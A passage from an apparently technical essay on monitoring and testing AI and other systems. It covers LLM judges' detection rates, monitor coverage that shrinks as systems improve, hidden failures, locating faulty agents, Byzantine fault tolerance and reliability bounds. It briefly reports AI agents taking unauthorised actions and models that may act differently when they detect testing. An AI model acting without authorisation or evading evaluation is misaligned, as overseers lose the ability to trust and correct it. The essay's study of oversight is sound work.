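When the judges saw only the final answer, they flagged about half of the answers and could not tell right from wrong. For most of the errors, even a more capable judge would have done no better. For example, if an agent skips a laboratory check but reports the same order it would have reported after doing the check, the judge sees identical text either way. The judges did better when they could also see the hospital record's responses.

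The agent's reasoning did not improve discrimination overall and lowered it by 0.18 for wrongly reported clinical values, possibly because a plausible explanation made the wrong value look right. Any monitor that relies on a model's written reasoning also becomes less useful as that reasoning becomes harder for people to read.

When given all the information, the judges detected about 81 per cent of the errors. If 1 per cent of real cases contained errors like these, and the false-alarm rate stayed at 6 per cent, only about one alarm in eight would be real. Ghafouri also reports that the judges and a rule-based checker, which used the full record, together detected 97 per cent of the errors. But the correct sequences were included partly because they had passed a rule-based checker, so the study cannot show how often such a checker raises false alarms.

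In this experiment, MedGemma, a model with medical training, did worse as a judge than the general-purpose model of the same size, and it was the only judge to miss potentially dangerous overdoses.

A judge can also flag a wrong answer for the wrong reason. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) gave seven models two versions of a clause from a document, along with answers that relied on the wrong version. The models objected to about 71 per cent of the faulty answers but named the fault in only 29 per cent. One model objected to 24 of 42 and never gave the right reason. Counting every objection as a detection would give that model a detection rate of 57 per cent, even though its objections may have been unrelated to the fault.

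When judges make mistakes, they often do so by accepting a wrong answer. *SLMJury* (2026) found that this accounted for 60 to 65 per cent of the mistakes made by the three best small judges. Adding judges may not help if they make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a panel of three language models repeated 82 of 83 confident mistakes by a specialised judging model.

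### Why detection can worsen as the system improves

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, showed by experiment why engineers can go wrong if they measure a monitor's coverage, c, once and keep using that figure while they improve the system. Engineers would like to reuse the figure because they could then multiply the system's latest failure rate by 1 − c to get the rate of failures the monitor misses.

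Suppose a system has 100 failures in some period and its monitor catches 90. Further training removes 80 of the failures that the monitor caught and 2 of the 10 that it missed. The system now has 18 failures, of which the monitor catches 10, so the monitor's coverage has dropped from 90 per cent to 56 per cent. The system is still slightly safer, because 8 failures get past the monitor instead of 10. But an engineer who assumed that coverage was still 90 per cent would expect only 1.8 undetected failures.

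Coverage falls whenever training removes a larger proportion of the failures that the monitor catches than of those it misses. This is likely when developers use the monitor's alarms to choose training examples. FAME's feedback loop does this, so its detection rate may fall after the first round of retraining. The detection rate fell for the same reason in the earlier example, where developers removed only the errors that the two models didn't share.

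In the experiment by Terrosi and colleagues, a learned controller drove a simulated car from camera images. A separate conventional monitor used a laser sensor to track obstacles and braked if a crash was imminent. The researchers saved the controller at five stages of training and tested each version in 2,400 scenarios, across four levels of traffic. They ran the controller without the monitor and recorded any crash. Then they replayed each run that had crashed, with the monitor switched on for the last two seconds before the crash, to see whether the monitor could prevent it.

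The table compares the second version of the controller with the fifth. Crash rates are per kilometre.

| Traffic | Crashes without the monitor | Coverage of the monitor | Crashes with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.50 → 0.29 | 0.76 → 0.57 | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 0.73 → 0.54 | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 0.75 → 0.60 | 0.173 → 0.204 |
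| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 0.74 → 0.60 | 0.192 → 0.220 |

At every traffic level, the fifth controller was safer than the second without the monitor but less safe with it. With twice the vehicles, the fifth controller crashed 26 per cent less often than the second without the monitor and 18 per cent more often with it. The simple example with 18 failures cannot produce this result, because training there only removed failures. Here, training must also have increased the rate of some crashes that the monitor couldn't prevent.

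Averaged over the four levels, the car with the fifth controller and the monitor crashed 0.174 times per kilometre. Combining that controller's crash rate with the monitor's coverage on the second controller would have given a prediction of 0.107, 39 per cent too low.

Terrosi and colleagues offer this as proof that the effect can happen and make no claim about how common it is. The car was far worse than any real one, and the data come from a single training run. The third controller was less safe than the second, so training did not always improve safety. The increase in ordinary traffic is small enough that it could be due to chance.

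The set-up also favoured the monitor, because the monitor could prevent crashes but not cause them. It raised false alarms in 0.4 to 1 per cent of the moments when the car was safe. The simulator ran at ten steps a second, so even 0.5 per cent is about three alerts a minute, though many probably came in bursts. On a real road, some of those alerts would make the car brake needlessly in front of other traffic.

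Coverage in this experiment means that the monitor both detected the danger and prevented the crash, so some of the fall in coverage may come from braking too late. For safety, the most important number is how many failures the monitor misses. This is harder to measure than the number of alarms because someone has to find those failures without the monitor.

### When the monitor has failed

A broken monitor raises no alarms, and neither does a working one when the system it watches makes no errors. The monitor's failure is therefore hidden in the same way as pump B's seized motor.

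Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe such a case at their own company, whose agent takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The company tests the agent on automatically generated conversations. A language-model judge reviews each conversation, and a gate then passes or fails it. In one batch of 100 conversations, the gate passed all of them, while human reviewers found 23 defects. In another batch, human reviewers identified nine recurring problems, and the gate caught two of them.

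The judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 concerned the customer's confirmation of an order or the contents of the cart. The judge could score only the agent's grasp of the customer's intent, its brand voice and its personalisation, so it filed 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". None of them made the gate fail a conversation, because nobody had connected the gate to the judge's scores. The gate responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks.

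The company's researchers sorted the notes by keyword, which doesn't show how many of the suspected bugs were real. So the judge's detection and false-alarm rates are still unknown.

Operators sometimes use a monitor's alarm rate to estimate the true error rate. If a is the share of answers that set off an alarm, then a = dπ + f(1 − π), and so

π = (a − f) / (d − f).

The formula works if the operator knows d and f from another source. A gate with no connection to the judge never responds to a wrong order, so a, d and f are all zero and the formula gives 0/0. As Zhang and colleagues point out, no correction can recover the error rate from such a gate. A report of zero failures from this gate contains no information about the agent.

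A monitor's sources of information can also fail. In a second part of *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, the judges received a line from a record stating whether each clause was current. When the researchers deleted some of the record's links, most models caught fewer of the affected faults than with no record. One model's detection rate fell from 41 per cent to 7, and another's from 92 to 67. The results cover only six to nine clauses per model, but they suggest that the judges trusted a damaged record over text they could have compared themselves.

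The arithmetic for the gas valve also applies to a monitor that fails. If a monitor stops working once a year on average and a team checks it every month, it is out of action for about λτ/2 = 1/24 of the time, which lowers a detection probability of 0.90 to 0.86. If nobody checks it, there is a 63 per cent chance that it has failed by the end of a year.

Unlike the ship-naming system, a monitor's alarm path is straightforward to proof-test. The team can insert a known wrong answer and see whether the alarm reaches a person. Inserting one mishandled order would have exposed the missing connection in the ordering system. The test measures d only if the inserted errors resemble the real ones.

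People who check a system's answers can also become worse at it over time. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that repeated good experiences make users rely on a system more than the evidence warrants, and that severe failures may be too rare to correct this. The article is a perspective piece with illustrative curves of rising reliance, so it doesn't measure how fast checking declines.

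### Evaluation blindness

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) proposes a formal definition of hidden failure. A system exhibits evaluation blindness if it is failing but every measurement its team has in place is within its normal range.

A monitor's blindness to a failure is structural if no calculation on the available signals could reveal the failure. Fixing it requires a new source of information. In Ghafouri's experiment, for example, a judge that receives only the final answer cannot detect the skipped laboratory check. The blindness is incidental if a calculation could reveal the failure but nobody has put it in place. A hospital that keeps a full log but doesn't examine it has this kind of blindness, and could fix it by using the log.

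The evidence is weaker than the definition. Bajaj gives four cases from training AI models, but three are known problems: a model learns to exploit the measure used to reward it, test questions leak into the training data, and a model's answers become less varied while each still scores well.

The fourth case is a bug in TRL, a widely used library for training language models. According to Bajaj, the library used an average over a whole sequence where it should have used a separate ratio for each word fragment, while all the usual training figures looked normal. But the title of the correction that Bajaj cites describes the opposite change, from separate ratios to an average, so one of them must have the direction wrong. Bajaj does not compare training runs with and without the bug, and does not know how many runs it affected.

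The classification of this bug is also doubtful. Bajaj calls the blindness structural but lists an audit of the individual ratios as a way to detect it. The training program has those ratios, so the blindness was incidental by the paper's own definition.

Bajaj collected 50 incidents involving systems already in use, of which 36 come from public sources and 14 are composites that Bajaj constructed. In 19 of the 36 public incidents (53 per cent), no alert fired and somebody discovered the failure through an audit, a review or a complaint. With so few incidents, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 37 to 68 per cent. That interval assumes a random sample, which this is not, because court cases and regulatory filings over-represent failures that did serious harm.

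Bajaj assigned the labels. A second engineer checked a sample of 20 incidents and agreed on the type of failure in all of them, but did not check whether the failures were silent. Five of the 19 silent incidents are silent by definition, because they belong to a category that Bajaj defines as failures of the measuring system itself. The collection also includes the UK Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which is conventional software from 1999. The 53 per cent suggests that silent failures are common among reported incidents, but it is not a good estimate for AI systems in general.

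The public, and in one case the developer, has also taken weeks or months to learn that AI agents had acted without authorisation. In August 2026 OpenAI learned that one of its agents had taken unauthorised actions on an Australian Medicare portal in June. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed incidents from its own tests that dated back to April. Anthropic may have noticed them earlier, so that interval is an upper limit on the delay in detection. We can measure these delays only for incidents that someone eventually discovers, so the typical delay looks shorter than it is.

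## Can the failed part be located?

A monitor's alarm shows that something is wrong, but repairing the fault requires finding the part that failed. Comparing two units is not enough, because a disagreement does not show which one is wrong.

A record of past performance helps a little. Suppose model A is wrong on 1 per cent of questions and model B on 10 per cent, independently. When they disagree, A is right about 91 per cent of the time, but someone who always sides with A can't tell which disagreements A got wrong. A third model can show which one is wrong by agreeing with the other, provided that only one of the three is wrong.

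### How many units does it take?

A system needs more units to survive more than one failure, and how many more depends on how a failed unit behaves. Here, f is the number of failed units the system must survive.

A failed unit is easiest to locate when it stops producing output. *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (Schneider, 1990) calls a failure "fail-stop" if the unit stops and the other units can detect that it has failed. Every output is then correct, so f + 1 units are enough to tolerate f failures. Missing output identifies the failed unit only if healthy units always respond within a known time, because otherwise a slow unit looks the same as one that has stopped.

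If failed units can produce wrong outputs, the system needs 2f + 1 units and a reliable voter to tolerate f failures, because the remaining f + 1 units are still a majority.

The hardest case is a failed unit that sends different values to different units. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, note that majority voting relies on all working computers giving the same output, which they will do only if they use the same input. That input usually comes from a single device. A broken sensor might send a voltage halfway between "zero" and "one", which one computer reads as zero and another as one, even if both read the same wire.

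The computers could try to fix this by comparing the values they received. Suppose a sensor reports to computers B and C, and at most one of the three devices is faulty. All working computers must use the same value, and if the sensor works, they must use the value it sent. Consider what B receives in two situations.

- The sensor works and sends "high" to both computers. C is faulty and reports to B that it received "low".
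- The sensor is faulty and sends "high" to B and "low" to C. C works and correctly reports "low" to B.

B receives the same messages in both situations. It must use "high" in the first, because the sensor works, so it must also use "high" in the second. Similarly, C must use "low" in the second situation, because as far as C can tell, the sensor works and B is faulty. The two working computers then use different values, and no exchange of messages between the three devices can prevent this.

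A third computer solves the problem. The sensor sends its value to all three computers, each computer passes the value it received to the other two, and each takes the majority of the three values it holds. If one computer is faulty, the other two each hold two true copies and one false copy. If the sensor is faulty, all three computers hold the same three values and reach the same result, although it may be wrong.

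In general, the system needs 3f + 1 units, including the sender, to tolerate f faulty ones. If 3f units were enough, three computers could each simulate f of them. One faulty computer would corrupt only f of the simulated units, so three computers could tolerate one failure, which is impossible.

| What a failed unit does | Units needed | To survive one failure | To survive two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
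| Stops, and the others can detect it | f + 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Gives wrong outputs to a reliable voter | 2f + 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Sends different values to different units, in unsigned messages | 3f + 1 | 4 | 7 |

A system can survive a failure in this way without locating it. Suppose computer B receives "high" from the sensor, "high" from C and "low" from D. Either D is faulty or the sensor sent D a different value. B uses "high" in both cases, but the three values don't show whether D or the sensor needs repair.

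Signatures that a faulty unit cannot forge would resolve this. If D can show the sensor's signature on "low", the sensor has signed two different values and must be faulty. Lamport and colleagues show that with signed messages, the working units can agree on an input no matter how many others are faulty, though a vote on the final outputs still needs a working majority. Signatures also reduce the number of messages needed. The unsigned method takes 9 messages to distribute one value with four units and 156 with seven.

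### Units that test one another

A system can have its units test each other instead of comparing their outputs. Preparata, Metze and Chien (1966), in *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, worked out when the test results are enough to locate every faulty unit. They assume that a working unit always tests correctly and that a faulty unit's results may be right or wrong.

To locate up to f faulty units in one round of tests, the system must have at least 2f + 1 units. With only 2f units, half could be faulty, and each half might pass its own members and fail the other half. The results would look the same whichever half was faulty.

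Each unit also needs at least f others to test it. If fewer do, they might all be faulty, leaving no reliable evidence about that unit. *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems* (Hakimi and Amin, 1974) showed that these two conditions are also sufficient if no two units test each other.

Five units in a ring, each testing the next, can locate one faulty unit. Suppose unit 5 reports that unit 1 is faulty, and the other four tests pass. If only one unit can have failed, it is unit 1. If two can have failed, unit 2 may be faulty as well, because only unit 1 tests it. Locating two faulty units at once would take ten tests instead of five. But unit 1 is faulty either way, so a repair crew can replace it and run the tests again. Repairing one unit at a time needs fewer tests, but the system runs longer with a fault in it.

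### The Airbus A330 upset of 2008

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began sending brief false values, or spikes. Two minutes later, the flight control computers pitched the nose down sharply. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. According to the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured.

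Only one of the aircraft's three units was wrong, so by the table above it had enough units. The weakness was in how the computers combined the values. To find the angle at which the wing meets the air, they checked all three values for consistency and then normally averaged those from units 1 and 2. If unit 1 or 2 differed too much from the others, they used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This worked very well against a single spike, but it could fail if another spike came 1.2 seconds after the first. The middle value of the three would have stayed within the range of the two good units, whatever the timing of the spikes.

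Detection partly worked. The faulty unit marked its inertial data, such as the aircraft's pitch, as invalid but sent its air data as valid. Its built-in tests covered almost every expected problem, but not this one. The crew received many warnings, most of them spurious. The computers caught isolated spikes by comparing data, but they responded by bridging a short gap in the data, and the unit kept sending spikes until it was shut down.

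Afterwards, investigators knew which unit had failed but could not find out why. The ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2009), an interim report, describes how they took the unit apart and tested its nine modules separately, subjected it to rapid changes of temperature and vibration, and examined components under high magnification. They also flew the aircraft for nearly 11 hours, two of them near a naval radio station, to measure interference. None of these tests revealed a relevant fault.

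The unit worked normally after its power was switched off and on. The same unit had sent similar spikes on the same aircraft in September 2006, and a different unit did so on another aircraft in December 2008. These are the only three known cases in over 128 million hours of operation. The ATSB concluded that the processor had probably attached the label of one quantity to the value of another, but could not establish what triggered this.

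A search for the failed part often finds nothing. According to the ATSB, when this airline's A330 crews reported faults in their air data units, in most cases maintenance staff found nothing wrong, returned the aircraft to service and had no further trouble with the unit.

Airbus did not know the cause, but it redesigned the calculation so that spikes of this kind could not pitch the aircraft down. The unit's manufacturer set out to improve the built-in tests. In the Boeing 777 upset of 2005, by contrast, the equipment had correctly located a failed accelerometer but later lost that information.

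### What would it mean to exclude a model?

All these methods classify a unit as either working or faulty, and treat a faulty unit as faulty until someone repairs it. A learned system that is wrong about one photograph may be right about the next thousand, so it isn't clear what excluding it would achieve.

Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. If the voter permanently excludes any model that is outvoted, it will exclude the first one after fewer than four questions on average. That model was just as accurate as the other two, and without it the remaining pair cannot settle a disagreement. One time in ten, the excluded model was the only one that was right. The proportion can be higher for real models, which often share wrong answers.

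An operator could instead ignore a model only on the inputs it handles badly. In the ship-naming system, the operator might use another model for ferries. The failed part is then a combination of a model and a kind of input, and the operator must find out which inputs that kind includes. If the model is wrong only about white ferries seen from the stern, a rule that covers all ferries discards many correct answers. If it is also wrong about some cruise ships, the same rule misses those errors.

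Tests between models have a similar problem. Preparata and colleagues assume that a working unit's tests are always correct. But a language model acting as a judge is right about some answers and wrong about others, so even a majority of good judges can reject a correct answer.

### Which agent made the mistake?

Locating the failed part has a clearer meaning when several models work in sequence. In a multi-agent system, one agent might plan the work, another search the web and a third write the answer. When the answer is wrong, developers want to know which agent made the mistake and at which step.

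*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) collects 184 failures from 127 such systems. A program had assembled the teams of agents behind 126 of the failures, and their logs have at most ten steps each. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a system built by hand, whose logs run to as many as 130 steps. Three experts labelled the agent and step responsible for each failure. This took them 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure, and they were unsure of 15 to 30 per cent of their labels before discussing them.

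The experts looked for the decisive error, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This definition can be hard to apply when there is more than one mistake. Suppose one agent opens the wrong company's accounts at step 3, and another makes an arithmetic mistake at step 10 that would have spoiled the answer anyway. Correcting either mistake alone leaves the answer wrong, so neither seems decisive. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by supposing that every action after the corrected step is also made right, which makes step 3 decisive. But if a developer repairs only step 3, the task will still fail.

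Language models, mainly GPT-4o, then searched the logs in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading it step by step until they found a mistake, or repeatedly narrowing it to the half that seemed to contain the mistake. Reading the whole log was best for naming the agent responsible, with an average accuracy of 53.5 per cent. Reading step by step was best for naming the step, at 14.2 per cent. Random guessing would score about 21 per cent for the agent and 12 per cent for the step, so the models did much better than chance at naming the agent but only slightly better at naming the step.

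An approximate location may still be useful. In the Magentic-One logs, the whole-log method came within five steps of the decisive error 43 per cent of the time. Although many individual verdicts were wrong, all three methods correctly identified the agent that made the largest number of decisive errors, so a developer could use them to decide which agent to improve first.

Later methods do better, mainly by following information through the log. A wrong statement may appear in ten steps, nine of which only repeat it. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a program correctly found that the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart are Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reached the final answer. Tracing the answer back to the program's output would identify the wrong step. The paper's method therefore checks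 whether each agent correctly used the information it received.

On 1,228 failed runs, the method identified the right step 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points more often than reading the whole log at once. Using only the dependencies between steps gave mixed results. Adding checks on how agents used the information raised accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 points in all four groups of runs where Guo and colleagues tested this.

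*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest accuracy so far for identifying the step at fault in the original 184 failures. The method traces the wrong final answer back through the steps that supplied its information, and looks for loops in which agents repeat the same failed attempt. It picks up to four suspect steps, and a language model judges whether correcting each one would have made the run succeed. The table gives accuracy when the model is not given the correct answer to the task.

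| Method | Agent, hand-built system | Step, hand-built system | Agent, assembled teams | Step, assembled teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12% | 4% | 29% | 19% |
| Whole log at once (Zhang and colleagues) | 53% | 4% | 51% | 14% |
| Step by step (Zhang and colleagues) | 33% | 9% | 26% | 15% |
| Tracing errors (Liao and colleagues) | 74% | 33% | 67% | 50% |

This is a large improvement on 2025, but a developer who relied on the method would still look at the wrong step in half to two-thirds of cases. On the hand-built system, it beat the previous best method by 3.45 percentage points, or two logs out of 58. Liao and colleagues used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Three newer models did worse with the same method, perhaps because its instructions suited GPT-4o, so the table doesn't show how well the strongest current models could do.

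The labels also limit what any method can prove, because they record what experts thought a correction would have done. The method's final check is likewise a model's estimate. Rerunning the system with the suspected step corrected would provide stronger evidence.

### Three faults at once

The failed part may also be outside the model. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025), Anthropic describes how three faults in its servers and software made its Claude models give worse answers during August and early September 2025.

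The first began on 5 August, when the company's routing software sent about 0.8 per cent of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change to how traffic was balanced made this far more common from 29 August, and in the worst hour it affected 16 per cent of the model's requests. The second began on 25 August, when a wrong setting on some servers put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and caused obvious errors in computer code. At about the same time, another change exposed a bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the chips, and the model sometimes failed to consider the most probable next word.

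Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Some users had serious problems while others noticed nothing, and the symptoms differed between models and types of server, so the reports did not point to a single cause.

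Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the task. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where failures had occurred. The compiler bug was especially hard to trace because it appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were on.

The company rolled back the incorrect setting after eight days and released a fix for the misrouting after 30 days. It rolled back the change behind the compiler bug on 4 September for the model most clearly affected, and on 12 September for another model after further complaints. Once engineers had found the incorrect setting, the repair was simple because they could return to a previous working configuration.

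### How would one know that a repair has worked?

If the ship-naming system mistakes certain ferries for warships, the developer can't fix it by restoring an earlier configuration, because the fault arose during training. Training the system further on photographs of those ferries may remove the fault, but it could also cause new errors on other ships.

The developer can easily repeat the original failure. Investigators could not make the air data unit's spikes return, but the old system will usually misname the same photograph again if nothing has changed. Running the retrained system on that photograph is a necessary but weak check, because if the photograph was in the new training data, the system may have learned the right name for it and still misname other ferries of the same kind.

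A better test uses ferry photographs that the developer kept out of training, preferably from other ports and cameras. If all the new training photographs came from one harbour, the system might have learned to associate the harbour's quay with ferries. It would then pass a test on fresh photographs from that harbour but fail elsewhere, because the original fault would still be there.

The developer also has to check the ships that the system used to name correctly. The figures below are invented.

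| | Photographs | Wrong before retraining | Wrong after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferries | 1,000 | 80 | 10 |
| Other ships | 9,000 | 120 | 140 |
| All ships | 10,000 | 200 | 150 |

The overall error rate falls from 2 to 1.5 per cent, but at a cargo port without ferries it rises from 1.3 to 1.6 per cent. A developer who looked only at the overall rate would miss this and call the repair a success. The 20 extra errors may understate the change. If retraining corrected 30 of the 120 old errors on other ships, it must have introduced 50 new ones. To find them, the developer would have to compare the two versions photograph by photograph.

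Testing a repair to an agent also requires repeated runs, because agents' behaviour varies from one run to the next. Suppose a team of agents fails at a task 60 per cent of the time, then succeeds after a developer rewrites one agent's instructions. The team would have succeeded 40 per cent of the time without the change, so one success is little evidence of a repair. Five successes in a row would happen only about 1 per cent of the time if nothing had improved. They would show that the team had become more reliable at this task, but not that the developer had found the original fault, since clearer instructions to one agent can compensate for a mistake that another agent still makes.

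## What can testing show about failures nobody sees?

Five successes in a row are good evidence of a repair when the old failure rate was 60 per cent. They are almost useless for detecting a fault that causes one failure in a thousand runs, because a system with that fault would pass all five tests 99.5 per cent of the time.

If a system fails each test independently with probability p, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the failure rate at which the system would have a 5 per cent chance of passing all n tests. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for small p gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After 10,000 tests without a failure, a tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the system fails on at most three inputs in 10,000.

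That claim holds only if the tester notices every failure. If the tester notices each failure with probability d, a test produces a visible failure with probability pd, and the bound on p becomes 3/(nd).

| Detection probability d | Upper bound on p after 10,000 clean tests | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003 | one failure in 3,300 |
| 0.5 | 0.0006 | one in 1,700 |
| 0.1 | 0.003 | one in 330 |

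If the tester does not know d, testing gives no useful bound on the failure rate. If the tester noticed only one failure in a thousand, a system that fails on a fifth of all inputs would still have a 14 per cent chance of a clean record.

A lower limit on d is enough, and a tester can get one by running the check on known failures. If it catches 27 out of 30, d is at least 0.76 with 95 per cent confidence, and the bound on p is about four in 10,000. The tester can be only 90 per cent confident in this result, because each of the two limits has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. But known failures are those somebody has already noticed, so d measured on them is probably too high.

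### When the checker raises false alarms

A language model that judges answers will flag some correct ones, so even a perfect system won't have a clean record. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) deals with this by estimating the judge's detection rate d and false-alarm rate f from a small set of answers that people have labelled. To show that the failure rate is below some target α, the tester then checks whether the judge flags less than

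f + (d − f)α

of the answers. With d = 0.9, f = 0.05 and a target of 1 per cent, the threshold is 5.85 per cent.

The judge would flag 5 per cent of a perfect system's answers, so the test depends on a difference of 0.85 percentage points. If f is really 6 per cent, a system that never fails will not pass, and if it is 4 per cent, a system can fail on up to 2.2 per cent of inputs and still meet the threshold. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a small set of answers labelled by both people and the judge with a larger set labelled by the judge alone, and uses data to limit the range of possible values for d and f. This makes better use of the labels, but the tester still needs people who can recognise the failures.

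### Do the tests resemble use?

All these bounds apply only to inputs like those in the tests. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the same program can be much less reliable for one user than for another, and that nobody knew how to convert a failure rate measured in one setting into a rate for another. If the ship-naming system misnames half of all ferries but its test photographs contain no ferries, it can pass 10,000 tests and still misname one ship in ten at a port where a fifth of the ships are ferries.

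The tests must also be independent. A camera that takes 25 frames a second produces 10,000 frames in less than seven minutes, but they aren't independent tests, because a car that recognises a pedestrian in one frame will usually recognise the same pedestrian in the next. Some language models can also tell when they are being tested and may behave differently, in which case even realistic questions won't make the test representative.

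### Why can't testing alone show a very low failure rate?

The aviation limit of about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours is less strict than it looks. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if one system on each aircraft just met the limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure from that system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems. But by the formula 3/n, showing through testing that a system meets the limit would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

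Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reach a similar result for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A tester with one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would be 114 years.

Developers also fix faults as they find them, but the remaining faults can take too long to find for testing to follow the improvement to the target. Testing finds common faults early, and each later fault takes longer to appear and contributes less to the failure rate. Butler and Finelli extrapolated this improvement using data from an earlier experiment, in which one program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after one fix and on fewer than one in 1,000 after six. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach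 the target, but the last fault would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

The safety target for cars is lower, but showing that they meet it still takes a lot of driving. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) discusses a calculation by the research organisation RAND that automated cars would have to drive about five billion miles to show that they have 20 per cent fewer fatal accidents per mile than human drivers. Cars that were exactly that safe would have about 43 fatal accidents over that distance.

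A system that rarely has to act is much easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough for the one-in-a-billion target. A flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second, so it doesn't have this advantage. Someone also has to decide whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it.

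Now that computing is cheaper, judging whether test results are correct is harder than running enough tests. In *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini write that simulation makes very long tests feasible, so confidence depends more on whether we can trust the test equipment and the "oracle" that decides whether an answer is correct. Running a thousand times as many tests reduces the bound a thousandfold for failures that the oracle recognises, but doesn't reduce it for failures that the oracle misses.

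The international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

### What can earlier evidence add?

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, such as how its developers worked and how similar systems have performed. Bayesian methods let them combine this knowledge with test results. They assign a probability to each possible failure rate before testing (the prior), then update those probabilities as results come in.

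Littlewood and Strigini show that, under a prior meant to represent complete ignorance, a program that has run for t hours without failing has an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. A thousand hours without failure therefore justify even odds on the next thousand. An assessor who can test for only a thousand hours but wants even odds on a million must already believe, before testing, that the program is close to that reliable.

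A developer's past successes do not justify such a belief. If a method has produced a good enough system in all n attempts, an assessor who started with no opinion of the method should put its chance of succeeding next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the new system still has a one-in-twelve chance of missing its target.

The choice of prior can also unintentionally determine the answer. To avoid this, *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced what is now called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence supports, such as "I am 75 per cent sure that the failure rate is below one in 100,000", and then takes the least favourable result that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give.

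*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows how much an assessor's prior assumptions about the failure rate can change the amount of testing needed. Suppose an assessor wants to be 99 per cent sure that a program will handle its next 46 demands. If every failure rate between 0 and 1 seems equally likely at first, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough. If the assessor accepts only what this prior implies about three ranges of failure rate (below one in a million, from there to one in 10,000, and above that), the requirement rises to 46,861 demands.

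The worst prior in this case, which the conservative method uses, puts almost all its weight on a failure rate of about 2.4 in 10,000. Testing would probably have revealed a much higher rate, and a much lower one would do little harm in the next 46 demands.

Strong evidence of another kind helps more. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure that a simple program has no faults at all, and has no idea how often it fails if it does have one. Before any testing, the chance that the program handles the next k demands is at least 90 per cent. After it has handled k demands correctly, the formula in Salako and Muhammad's work gives at least 97 per cent for the next k, compared with 50 per cent for the assessor who started from ignorance. (One failure would reduce the guarantee to zero, because the program would certainly have a fault and nothing would limit how bad it was.)

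Mathematical proof or exhaustive review might justify believing that a small shutdown system for a nuclear reactor has no faults. Salako and Zhao (2022) say in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that driving software cannot justify this belief, because it relies on imperfect machine learning. An assessor of a learned system has to argue instead that its faults are rare, which is harder to support without using the tests themselves as evidence.

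### Can more clean tests lower confidence?

Salako and Zhao also consider an assessor who doubts that the tests are independent. Their model has one probability that a test fails and another that a test fails if the previous one did, so it can represent tests that tend to succeed or fail together. More tests without a failure can eventually make such an assessor less confident.

An invented example shows why. Before testing, the assessor considers three possibilities:

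- the failure rate is one in 100,000 and the tests are independent (75 per cent);
- the rate is one in 10,000 and the tests are independent (15 per cent);
- the rate is one in 10,000 but all the tests share one fate, so that if the first passes, the rest do too (10 per cent).

The assessor wants to know whether the better rate is the true one.

| Clean tests | Probability that the better rate is true |
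|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 30,000 | 84% |
| 100,000 | 73% |
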